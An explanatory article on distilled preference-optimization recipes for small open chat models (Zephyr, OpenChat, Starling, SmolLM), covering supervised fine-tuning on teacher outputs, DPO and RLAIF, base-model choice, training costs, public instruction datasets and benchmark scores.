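# Distilled preference-optimization recipes for small open chat models: Zephyr, OpenChat, Starling and SmolLM

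## What a distilled chat recipe is

A distilled chat recipe is a procedure for turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, using a stronger model in place of human writers and raters. The stronger model, called the *teacher*, writes answers for the smaller model, the *student*, to imitate. The teacher also judges which of several answers to a prompt is better.

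In late 2023, small teams used recipes of this kind to build competitive chat assistants from open models of about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best known is Zephyr, from a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) reported in *Zephyr* that their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 data-center graphics processors and that the method needed no human annotation.

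### What a base model does with a question

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that comes mostly from the web. When a user types a question, the model produces text that would plausibly follow it on a page, which may not be an answer. On an exam paper, for instance, one question often follows another.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) includes several outputs from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 continued with three more story assignments. Another prompt included some code and asked what one of its lists was for, and GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options without picking one. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate this behavior, and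 they note that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. The base model therefore often has the relevant knowledge but doesn't consistently respond to a question by answering it.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a plainer example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT, OpenAI's further-trained version of GPT-3, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

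That further training is small compared with the original training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put it at under 2% of the original compute and data, and described its effect as unlocking capabilities that GPT-3 already had. A small team can attempt training on this scale because another organization has already paid for the base model.

### The method with human labels, and what the teacher takes over

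OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a procedure that relied on about 40 contractors and became standard under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, called demonstrations, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This step is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The dataset covered about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, because people can usually judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an excellent one. OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for quality. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Under the usual assumption, a contractor is equally likely to prefer either answer when the difference is zero, and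 has about a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer when it is one and about 88% when it is two. Training adjusts the reward model so that these differences fit the contractors' choices.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and the PPO (proximal policy optimization) algorithm updated the language model to favor higher-scoring answers. A penalty kept the language model close to its SFT version, because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

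Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size. But the procedure suits a company better than a small team, because someone has to hire, screen and instruct the labelers. The reinforcement learning pipeline also involves training several language models and generating text throughout the final stage, and it is often unstable, according to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

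Zephyr's recipe keeps the outline and changes who or what does each job.

| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Zephyr (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Contractors wrote answers; about 13,000 prompts | GPT-3.5 wrote whole dialogues; about 200,000 after filtering |
| Preferences | Contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt; about 33,000 prompts | GPT-4 scored four answers per prompt; about 64,000 prompts |
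| Reward model | A separate model with six billion parameters | None |
| Final training | PPO on freshly generated answers | DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs |

The right-hand column reflects two independent changes. The first is *distillation*, which replaces the contractors with a teacher model. SFT on the teacher's answers is called *distilled SFT*, and the teacher's scores or rankings are called *AI feedback*. The second is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model can itself serve as the reward model, so a fairly simple loss can train it directly on pairs of answers.

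Either change can be made without the other. DPO also works on human preferences, and a team can train a reward model on AI feedback and then do reinforcement learning, which is known as RLAIF. Zephyr makes both changes, an approach called *distilled DPO*.

"Without human labels" means that the project bought no new human labels. A good deal of human judgment still reaches the student model indirectly. People wrote the scoring instructions that GPT-4 followed and many of the prompts, and GPT-4 was itself trained on human feedback. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give such training as a reason to expect strong models to judge much as people do.

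### One prompt through the recipe

In the SFT stage, the teacher, GPT-3.5, writes an answer to a question such as "How do I clean my car?" The training software then feeds the question and answer together to the student. At each token of the answer, the student assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software adjusts the student's parameters slightly to make the teacher's actual next token more likely. Over about 200,000 dialogues, the student learns to answer questions.

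It also learns the *chat template*, the fixed markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When Tunstall and colleagues skipped SFT and went straight to DPO, the model often gave a reasonable answer and then kept printing strings of empty turn markers.

The preference stage uses new prompts. Suppose one of them is the Moon-landing request. The answers come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset for which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to weak open models so that the answers would differ in quality. Say the draw gives GPT-4, a Llama 2 chat model, Falcon and Alpaca.

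GPT-4 then grades all four answers side by side against written standards. It scores each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a short rationale. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it sometimes graded its own answers. The four answers' average scores might be 4.75, 4.25, 3.5 and 2.

Zephyr's team turned such scores into a *preference pair*. The answer with the highest average became the *chosen* one. They picked the *rejected* one at random from the other three, perhaps the 3.5 answer in this example, rather than always taking the worst, to make the comparisons more varied and harder. The pair records which answer won but not by how much, so the training that follows treats narrow and wide wins the same.

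DPO starts with two copies of the SFT student. One is frozen and serves as the *reference model*, and the other is trained. For each pair of answers, neither written by the student, the software computes how probable both answers are under each copy. It then adjusts the trained copy so that the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it is under the frozen copy. Pairs that the student still orders wrongly have the largest effect. This stage doesn't require generating any text, which is much of the reason it takes little compute.

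### How to read the scores of the time

Three public yardsticks dominated claims about these models, and two of them used a language model as the judge.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 two-turn conversations, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. In a typical one, the user asks for a travel post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10, and a model's result is the average over all 160 replies. The Zephyr paper's figure of 160 questions counts each turn separately. The base model LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, a chat model built from it 6.39, GPT-3.5 7.94 and GPT-4 8.99. Zephyr's 7.34 is well above the scores of the early open chat models and below that of GPT-3.5. The evidence for trusting GPT-4 as a judge was that it agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons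 in which neither declared a tie, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

AlpacaEval instead reports a win rate, the percentage of 805 prompts on which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to that of a fixed baseline. The first version used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline, so a score of 50 means only parity with that model. By late 2023 the better chat models scored around 90, which left little room to tell them apart. Version 2.0 switched the baseline to the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, according to the *alpaca eval* documentation, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. AlpacaEval's leaderboard page also includes a caution that the judge may favor long answers and models fine-tuned on the judge's own outputs. Zephyr is one of those fine-tuned models, and its developers name GPT-4's role as evaluator as the main limitation of their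 study.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard scored models automatically on academic tests, without a judge. It began with four tests: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25. A model's average depends heavily on which tests it includes. Hugging Face's model card, *zephyr-7b-beta*, lists an average of 52.15 over seven tests, including grade-school math problems on which Zephyr scored 12.74. Over the original four tests, the same model averages about 66.

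### From Alpaca to SmolLM3

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started this line of recipes at Stanford with *Alpaca*, released on March 13, 2023. They used text-davinci-003 to expand 175 human-written instructions into 52,000 examples with answers, then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on them. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Alpaca used only distilled SFT. It was restricted to research use, in part because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

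Seventeen days later a group from several universities released Vicuna. They fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, again with no preference stage. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. It also used GPT-4 to grade the answers, which it called a "fun and non-scientific evaluation", and MT-Bench grew out of this work.

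The DPO paper followed in May 2023. In September, Wang, Cheng and colleagues published *OpenChat* (2023). They saw that shared conversations like Vicuna's were uneven in quality, since about 6,000 came from GPT-4 and the rest from the weaker GPT-3.5. They labeled each conversation with its source so that their model could learn the difference without preference pairs.

Zephyr, built on the then-new Mistral 7B, appeared in October 2023 and was among the first open models to distill the preference stage as well as the demonstrations. Starling followed in November from a Berkeley group. In *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues started from OpenChat 3.5, another descendant of Mistral 7B, rather than from Zephyr. They applied RLAIF, in which GPT-4 ranked answers, a reward model was trained on the rankings, and the chat model was then tuned against that reward model with reinforcement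 learning.

In July 2025, Hugging Face applied the approach to a smaller model, the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3. By then the teacher could be an open model. Some of SmolLM3's preference pairs contrast an answer from Qwen3-32B, a large open model, with one from a much smaller model in the same family.

Small open models in 2026 learn largely from synthetic text, including long worked solutions written by stronger reasoning models, and from math and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Developers still use preference pairs, but usually in one of several training stages.

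## Choosing the base model, and why the recipe spread after Mistral 7B

A few hours of fine-tuning are unlikely to give a base model knowledge or reasoning ability it lacks, so the choice of base matters. Zephyr, OpenChat 3.5 and Starling are all built on Mistral 7B, which the Paris startup Mistral AI released on September 27, 2023.

### What Mistral 7B offered

In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) compared their model with Llama 2, the open model family Meta had released that July. They reran every test with their own code rather than copying Meta's published scores. The figures below are percentages.

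| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge across subjects) | 44.4 | 55.6 | 60.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 43.2 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 77.1 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 24.7 | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math, majority of eight attempts) | 16.0 | 34.3 | 52.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 11.6 | 18.9 | 30.5 |

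Mistral 7B is well ahead of Llama 2 7B, and it beats Llama 2 13B on almost every benchmark. Jiang and colleagues wrote that it beats the 13B model on "all metrics", but Llama 2 13B leads by 0.2 points on Natural Questions. Mistral's advantage is largest in math and code. They estimated that a Llama 2 model would need more than three times as many parameters to match it on reasoning tests and MMLU, but only 1.9 times as many on knowledge tests, probably because Mistral 7B's small size limits how many facts it can store.

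Mistral AI also listed the smallest model at each date to score above 60% on MMLU. In 2021 it was DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla (70 billion) followed in 2022, Llama 2 (34 billion) in July 2023, and then Mistral 7B two months later.

Mistral 7B is an ordinary 32-layer transformer with two changes that save memory and time. In a transformer's attention step, the model matches each token's *query* against the stored *keys* of earlier tokens, then draws on the corresponding *values*. The first change, *grouped-query attention*, divides 32 sets of queries among only eight sets of keys and values, which cuts the stored data to a quarter. The second, *sliding window attention*, limits each token's direct attention to 4,096 tokens, although information from further back can still reach it through the lower layers.

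Mistral 7B's grouped-query attention and sliding-window attention do not obviously explain its test scores. Both mainly reduce the memory and computation needed to run the model, and Zephyr's SFT used sequences of 2,048 tokens, too short for the sliding window to matter. The model's quality more likely comes from its training data, which Jiang and colleagues did not describe.

The license also mattered, because it let anyone post a finished fine-tuned model. Mistral AI released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0 and wrote in its announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), that the model "can be used without restrictions". Nathan Lambert recalled in *Aligning Open Language Models*, a 2024 lecture at Stanford, that the first LLaMA's license kept people from uploading its weights to Hugging Face. Fine-tuners instead uploaded the difference between their weights and Meta's, and users had to run a script to combine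 the two.

However, a permissive license on the base model doesn't remove the teacher model's terms of use. Zhu and colleagues released Starling under Apache 2.0 on the condition that nobody use it to compete with OpenAI, whose models had supplied the rankings used in its training.

### How much of Zephyr's score came from the base

Mistral AI's own chat model suggests that much of the performance of these small chat models came from the base model. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on public instruction datasets, with no "proprietary data or training tricks", and called the result a simple and preliminary demonstration. It scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, above the 6.65 of Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback. Visitors to a public comparison site also preferred it, though only by 5,020 votes to 4,143. Its MT-Bench score had a standard deviation of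 0.07 over ten runs, which helps in judging whether a small difference between models is meaningful.

Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, is the closest equivalent to Zephyr on a different base model. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 at three sizes on their own instruction mixture, then ran DPO with Zephyr's preference data and settings. The table compares the Tülu 2 models' MT-Bench scores with those of Zephyr and Neural-chat-7b-v3-1, Intel's DPO-trained version of Mistral 7B, which Zhu and colleagues list.

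| Base model | Chat model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Tülu 2 | 6.30 | 6.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Tülu 2 | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | Tülu 2 | 7.49 | 7.89 |
| Mistral 7B | Neural-chat-7b-v3-1 | – | 6.84 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr | 6.64 | 7.34 |

Mistral 7B with SFT alone beats Llama 2 7B with SFT and DPO. But the base model can't fully explain the scores, since Neural-chat and Zephyr share the same base and score half a point apart. Neural-chat only matches Mistral AI's own chat model, which was trained without DPO.

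The Tülu rows are the most informative because only the size of the base changes, while the data and settings stay the same. DPO added 0.40 points at 70 billion parameters, 0.30 at 13 billion and nothing at seven billion. On Mistral 7B it added 0.70. Capability alone doesn't predict the size of the gain, since Llama 2 70B is a stronger model than Mistral 7B and gained less. But preference training may raise MT-Bench scores only when the base is capable enough to produce the better answers that the preferences favor. In that case, Mistral 7B would have been necessary for Zephyr's result as well as a better starting point.

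On AlpacaEval, by contrast, the choice between Llama 2 and Mistral made little difference. DPO raised the win rate of the small Tülu model, built on Llama 2, from 73.9% to 85.1%, and Ivison and colleagues measured Zephyr, built on Mistral, at 86.3% with the same judge. The gap was much larger on MMLU, where Zephyr scored 58.6 and the small Tülu model 50.7, much as one would expect from their bases. The preference stage seems able to make a weak base *sound* about as good as a stronger one, at least to a judge that compares single answers.

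All these comparisons are weakened by differences in the models' training data. Zephyr's SFT data came from GPT-3.5 alone, Tülu's 326,154 examples came from many sources, including human writers, and Neural-chat used other data at both stages. Differences in instruction data can even lead a model with a weaker base to score higher. On grade-school math, the small Tülu model scored 34.5 and Zephyr 28.0, although Zephyr's base, Mistral 7B, is far better for math. Tülu's mixture included training problems from the same benchmark.

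### One recipe on several bases

After Google released Gemma 7B in early 2024, Hugging Face repeated the recipe on it. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Gemma*, the result scored 7.81 on MT-Bench, against 7.34 for the original Zephyr and 6.38 for Google's own chat version. But it scored lower than the original Zephyr on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check (28.76 against 43.81), and on the average of four groups of academic tests (47.47 against 51.08). The team had also switched to a smaller set of dialogues and about 7,000 preference pairs, so these differences can't be attributed to the base model alone.

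Weights & Biases, an experiment-tracking company, stayed closer to the original recipe on Gemma 7B. Its Hugging Face model card lists 60.60 on MMLU and 60.84 on ARC, both within about a point of Zephyr. On TruthfulQA, it lists 42.48, compared with Zephyr's 57.44. In *Question*, a discussion thread about the same company's models, the user eengad reported that the two-billion-parameter Gemma scored 4.22 on MT-Bench after SFT and 4.35 after DPO. This is only one user's run, but it fits the pattern of weak base models gaining little.

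*SimPO* (2024), a paper on an alternative to DPO, has the cleanest design. It trained Mistral 7B and Meta's newer Llama 3 8B with the same pipeline, modeled on Zephyr's, using the same dialogues for SFT and then the same preference data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reuses that set-up and reports MT-Bench scores after SFT alone of 4.82 for Llama 3 8B and 4.53 for Mistral 7B. Both are far below the 6.64 that Tunstall and colleagues reported for Mistral 7B after SFT on the same dialogues, so the scoring must differ and only the gap between the two models is informative. That gap is about 0.3 points, close to the 0.34 between the SFT versions of Zephyr and the small Tülu model.

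At the SFT stage, replacing a good base model with a somewhat better one of similar size seems to add about a third of a point on MT-Bench. The remaining 0.7 points or so of Zephyr's lead over the small Tülu model appeared during DPO. Nobody has separated how much of that remainder came from Mistral 7B and how much from the dialogues used to fine-tune it before DPO.

### What a run cost

Tunstall and colleagues report that each Zephyr experiment took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100s, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. That would cost $64 to $128 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, or $128 to $256 at $4. A team that ran SFT and DPO as separate experiments might have paid for two. These figures exclude failed attempts, the training of the base model, and the teacher's dialogues and scores, which other groups had already published. The Gemma version took 105 minutes on eight of Nvidia's newer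 H100s, or 14 GPU-hours, according to a post on Hugging Face. DPO on the largest Tülu model took much longer, about seven days on a 512-core cluster of Google's processors.

Zephyr needed several GPUs because fully fine-tuning Mistral 7B takes more memory than one GPU has. The model's 7.3 billion parameters occupy about 15 gigabytes at two bytes each. Ordinary full fine-tuning also stores a gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages for every parameter. This usually brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or some 117 gigabytes for Mistral 7B, and an A100 holds 80. DPO also keeps a frozen reference model in memory.

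QLoRA reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning by compressing the base model to about four bits per parameter, freezing it, and training only small added matrices. Lambert noted that many consumer graphics cards have only 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, so their owners need such techniques to fine-tune models of this size. Hugging Face published QLoRA versions of both Zephyr stages. For *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, it lists a learning rate ten times that of the full version and 74% accuracy in ranking held-out preference pairs.

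Tunstall and colleagues hadn't tried methods of this kind but expected them to give similar results. Ivison and colleagues tried QLoRA at the SFT stage. It lowered Llama 2 7B's MMLU score by less than two points, but cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 73.9% to 56.1%. The AlpacaEval loss shrank to eight points at 70 billion parameters, but that doesn't help someone with one small graphics card.

### How Zephyr began, and how others reused it

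Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face and the last author of the Zephyr paper, described how the model came about in a LinkedIn post reproduced by Park (2023) in *Model*. Lewis Tunstall and Edward Beeching were discussing the new Mistral model at a company gathering when one of them suggested fine-tuning it with DPO, which their team had just written code for. The next day they searched the Hugging Face Hub, where the company hosts shared models and data, and found two public datasets from a Tsinghua University group, UltraChat and UltraFeedback. After a few rounds of training, they had the strongest model they had ever seen on their chat benchmarks, and a colleague proposed writing a paper. Wolf wrote that all this took "just a few weeks".

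This is a founder's account of a company success, but the dates support the claim of speed, since Zephyr appeared within about a month of Mistral 7B. The base model, method, dialogues, preference data and training code already existed, and the team combined them and found settings that worked.

Finding the settings was harder than it sounds. The DPO paper had been public since May, but Lambert, who worked on the project before leaving Hugging Face, said that "we were kind of losing hope on DPO at many times". A very low learning rate, 0.0000005, was one of the keys. DPO suited small teams because ordinary training software already computes the probabilities it needs.

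The team published its settings and instructions in the *alignment handbook*, an open repository of code and recipes, and put the filtered datasets on the Hub, so anyone with the hardware could repeat the run or change one part of it. Ivison and colleagues reused the DPO settings unchanged and were surprised that they still worked at 70 billion parameters. Not every base model was easy to tune, even with the handbook. Hugging Face introduced its Gemma recipe by saying that the community had struggled to preference-tune that model. But Zephyr's pipeline has remained a standard experimental setup, and researchers were still testing new preference methods on it in February 2026.

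Public rankings gave people a reason to try. Lambert dates the launches of Chatbot Arena (where visitors vote between anonymous models), AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and the Open LLM Leaderboard to between early May and early July 2023. He argued that an engineer needs feedback within 10 to 15 minutes, without paying people to compare answers. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench came close to that, and a small team could immediately compare its model with Meta's or OpenAI's.

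People then began building on the derived models too. The Hub lists 173 adapters (small sets of added weights, such as QLoRA produces), 10 full fine-tunes, 19 merges with other models and 17 compressed copies derived from Starling, which is two steps removed from Mistral 7B. Most of these take little compute to make, so the counts are a better measure of how easily people could build on Starling than of how good the results were.

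### Choosing a small base model in 2026

Mistral 7B is now an outdated choice of base model. *Ministral 3* (2026) presents base models from the same company with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, again under Apache 2.0. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 76.1 on MMLU, compared with 60.1 for Mistral 7B, and accepts 256,000 tokens of text, compared with about 8,000. The paper compares the new models with base models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 3 families under identical test settings.

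| Base model | MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | TriviaQA (facts) | MATH (competition math) | Multilingual MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 79.4 | 63.9 | 57.6 | 70.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 79.3 | 68.1 | 62.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.6 | 64.0 | 29.4 | 51.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 73.5 | 59.2 | 60.1 | 65.2 |

Mistral AI tested its competitors' models itself, so narrow leads deserve little weight. The differences in what each model does well are more useful. Gemma 3 4B recalls far more trivia than Qwen 3 4B but is much weaker in math and in languages other than English. Of the two, Qwen is therefore the better base for a math tutor and Gemma for a quiz assistant, even with the same memory budget.

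Memory limits and license terms first narrow the choice of base models. The base then largely determines which facts, languages and kinds of problem the assistant can handle, as Gudibande and colleagues argued in May 2023. Languages need particular care because a training recipe can weaken the base model's abilities in them. DPO on mostly English preference data cut the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model's score on a multilingual reading test from 53.6 to 35.8.

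A base model in 2026 may also be less raw than Mistral 7B was. Mistral AI made the Ministral models by repeatedly cutting down a 24-billion-parameter model and training each smaller version to reproduce the original's predictions. *Ministral 3* reports that the smaller models score better when the teacher in this stage has had chat training, so the base model may pick up some of the teacher's habits as an assistant before SFT begins.

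Published scores can't show how a base model will respond to a particular recipe, so a small trial is worth the money. A team can fine-tune two or three candidates on the same few thousand dialogues and compare their answers to prompts from its own users. The trial should include the preference stage, since Llama 2 7B's score after SFT didn't indicate that DPO would leave its MT-Bench result unchanged.

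## Building the instruction data for supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning needs prompts and good answers to them. A strong teacher model can answer most prompts cheaply, so the harder job is finding varied prompts that resemble what people really ask.

### Where the prompts come from

The *self-instruct* method starts from a small set of seed instructions written by people. Given a few of these, the teacher model writes new instructions in the same style and then answers them. Alpaca's examples, which came from this method, are short, single exchanges, so they contain no follow-up questions for the student model to learn from. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that they average 91 tokens each.

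Logs that users share do contain follow-ups. Vicuna was trained on conversations from a site called ShareGPT. Real users wrote the prompts, including corrections and changes of mind. But people who post their conversations may not be typical users, and their messages can contain private information. To protect privacy, Ding and colleagues avoided human queries and had two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one as the user and the other as the assistant.

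Magpie, a 2024 method, needs no seeds or topics. It gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user turn in the chat template. The model continues with a plausible user message, then answers it in a second step. This works with open models such as Llama, where the developer controls the raw text the model receives.

### How Ding and colleagues built UltraChat

UltraChat, the source of Zephyr's SFT data, contains 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its designers reasoned that the opening line determines the topic of a conversation, so they put most of their effort into varying the opening lines.

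One part of the dataset consists of questions about the world. ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, ten questions per subtopic and ten more based on each of those questions, which comes to at most 165,000 questions. The team also generated questions about the 10,000 people, places and things that appear most often in Wikipedia, then sampled about 500,000 questions from the whole pool to open conversations. At least about two thirds of these must concern the Wikipedia entries.

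Another part covers writing tasks. ChatGPT produced instructions for 20 kinds of text, from emails to screenplays, and then rewrote about 80% of them in more detail. The last part contains requests for help with existing text. The team took 100,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages, and ChatGPT wrote five instructions for each, for a total of 500,000 openers.

The two ChatGPT copies then continued each conversation for three to seven rounds. The copy playing the user tended to slip into the assistant's role when it received only the conversation so far, so Ding and colleagues gave it a personality and, in writing tasks, reminded it of the goal. They also deleted excessive thanks to make the user's messages more realistic. The finished dialogues average 1,467 tokens, about 16 times the length of an Alpaca example.

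Two annotators rated each of 500 sampled dialogues from 0 to 1. Ding and colleagues report averages of 0.99 for honesty and 0.96 for helpfulness, although the annotators agreed with each other only modestly. Helpfulness was lowest, at 0.89, in the dialogues about existing text, where the simulated user often asked for information that the passage didn't contain and the teacher declined to answer. The dataset is entirely in English, and the team did not set out to generate math problems.

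### From 1.47 million dialogues to 200,000

Tunstall and colleagues first trained on all of UltraChat. The resulting model tended to use capital letters incorrectly. It also opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car.

A dataset of highly rated dialogues can still have this second fault. Each answer may be acceptable on its own, but if thousands open with the same phrase, the student learns it as a normal way to begin. Counting the most common openings across a dataset is a better check than reading a sample.

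The Zephyr team fixed capitalization errors in about 5% of the data with *truecasing*, a set of rules for restoring capitals. They then applied several filters to select helpful dialogues and remove the unwanted phrases. About 200,000 dialogues remained, or 14% of the original. The cleanup also removed some of the teacher's built-in caution. Hugging Face credits this removal with a higher MT-Bench score, but it also made harmful answers more likely.

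Tunstall and colleagues published no benchmark scores for the model trained on the full dataset, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Which tokens count

The training software turns each dialogue into one long sequence of tokens and minimizes this loss:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the student gives it. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for the rest. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore corrects the student most where it gave the teacher's wording a low probability.

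Ding and colleagues computed the training loss only on the assistant's tokens. The user's messages remained in the sequence as context, but the student wasn't trained to predict them. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) also excludes tool outputs, such as search results, from the loss for its three-billion-parameter model, because the model receives them as input and never has to generate them.

Without this mask, the student also learns to write users' questions, though this usually does little damage. In *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's account of training SmolLM3, masking added only a few points on most tests. It helped most on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, possibly because the masked model was less likely to repeat the prompt.

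Developers can easily leave the mask off by accident. According to *SFT Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used training tool, the tool counts only the answer toward the loss when the data has separate prompt and completion fields. For data stored as whole conversations, the developer has to turn on a separate option to get the same masking.

### Zephyr's settings

| Setting | Zephyr (7 billion parameters) | SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) |
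|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0003 |
| Sequences per update | 512 | 128 |
| Tokens per sequence | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 |

The *learning rate* controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. If it is too high, training can overwrite what the base model learned, and if it is too low, the student learns slowly. Zephyr's rate climbed to its peak over the first 10% of updates, the warmup, and then fell along a cosine curve. The exact shape probably matters little, since *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (Pareja et al.) found that simplifying the warmup and schedule in some ways did not hurt small models. The peak matters more, and it doesn't transfer well between models. SmolLM2's peak was 15 times Zephyr's, but in early tests on SmolLM3, Hugging Face got the best results at 0.000003 and 0.00001, both below Zephyr's.

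The *batch size* is the number of sequences processed before each update. Zephyr's batches held 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about a million tokens, and SmolLM2's settings give exactly the same total. Larger batches make each update more reliable but mean fewer updates. If the dialogues its team kept were as long as the UltraChat average, Zephyr's whole SFT stage took about 280 updates.

*Packing* joins several dialogues end to end until they fill a sequence. Otherwise the software pads short dialogues with empty tokens, which wastes computing time. Packing made Hugging Face's SmolLM3 tests three to five times faster. It also reduces the number of updates, which can hurt the model when the dataset is small. On a trial mixture of about 97,000 examples, packing lowered average scores once the batch size exceeded 32. Zephyr's dataset was about twice as large and its dialogues were long,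 but nobody has published a version trained without packing for comparison.

An *epoch* is one pass through the data. Tunstall and colleagues tried one to three epochs of SFT and got their best model from one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO. After more than one epoch of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse.

The best number of SFT epochs depends on the data and on the stage that follows, so a team that plans to run DPO should compare its SFT models after DPO as well as before. After one epoch on its final dataset, SmolLM2 scored 5.49 on MT-Bench and 46.7 on IFEval, while the version trained for two epochs scored 6.11 and 57.1. SmolLM3 was trained for four epochs.

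### Choosing among the public datasets

| Dataset | Teacher | Size | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, as in Vicuna | ChatGPT | 70,000 conversations | Removal of low-quality conversations |
| UltraChat | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.47 million dialogues; 200,000 for Zephyr | Truecasing; removal of stock phrases |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Mostly GPT-4 | About 1 million examples | Selection from existing datasets |
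| Magpie-Pro | Llama 3 70B | 1 million examples; 300,000 after filtering | Automatic quality scores |
| SmolTalk | Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B and others | 1.1 million examples | Quality and safety models; removal of near-duplicates |
| SmolTalk2 | Qwen3 32B and others | 1.8 billion tokens | Trial runs to set the proportions |

Ding and colleagues offer a rough comparison of UltraChat with ShareGPT. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B, the base of the larger Vicuna model, on all of UltraChat. The resulting model beat text-davinci-003 in 76.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and Vicuna beat it in 70.4%. On the researchers' own questions, GPT-4 scored the UltraChat model higher than Vicuna in math (8.77 against 8.07) and about the same in reasoning (6.80 against 6.90). So simulated users can substitute for real ones, but the gain on AlpacaEval was under six points, with about 20 times as many conversations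 as in the original Vicuna data.

*SmolLM2* (2025) provides the best controlled comparison of datasets. It fine-tunes the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model separately on each of several datasets, for one epoch each.

| SFT dataset | IFEval | MT-Bench | Grade-school math | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes | 30.0 | 1.02 | 42.9 | 20.3 |
| UltraChat | 27.3 | 4.66 | 30.4 | 15.8 |
| Magpie-Pro, one turn | 30.5 | 4.31 | 14.6 | 12.2 |
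| Magpie-Pro, several turns | 31.7 | 5.40 | 20.6 | 12.0 |
| Magpie-Ultra | 35.5 | 5.22 | 24.3 | 12.0 |
| SmolTalk | 46.7 | 5.49 | 43.8 | 18.2 |

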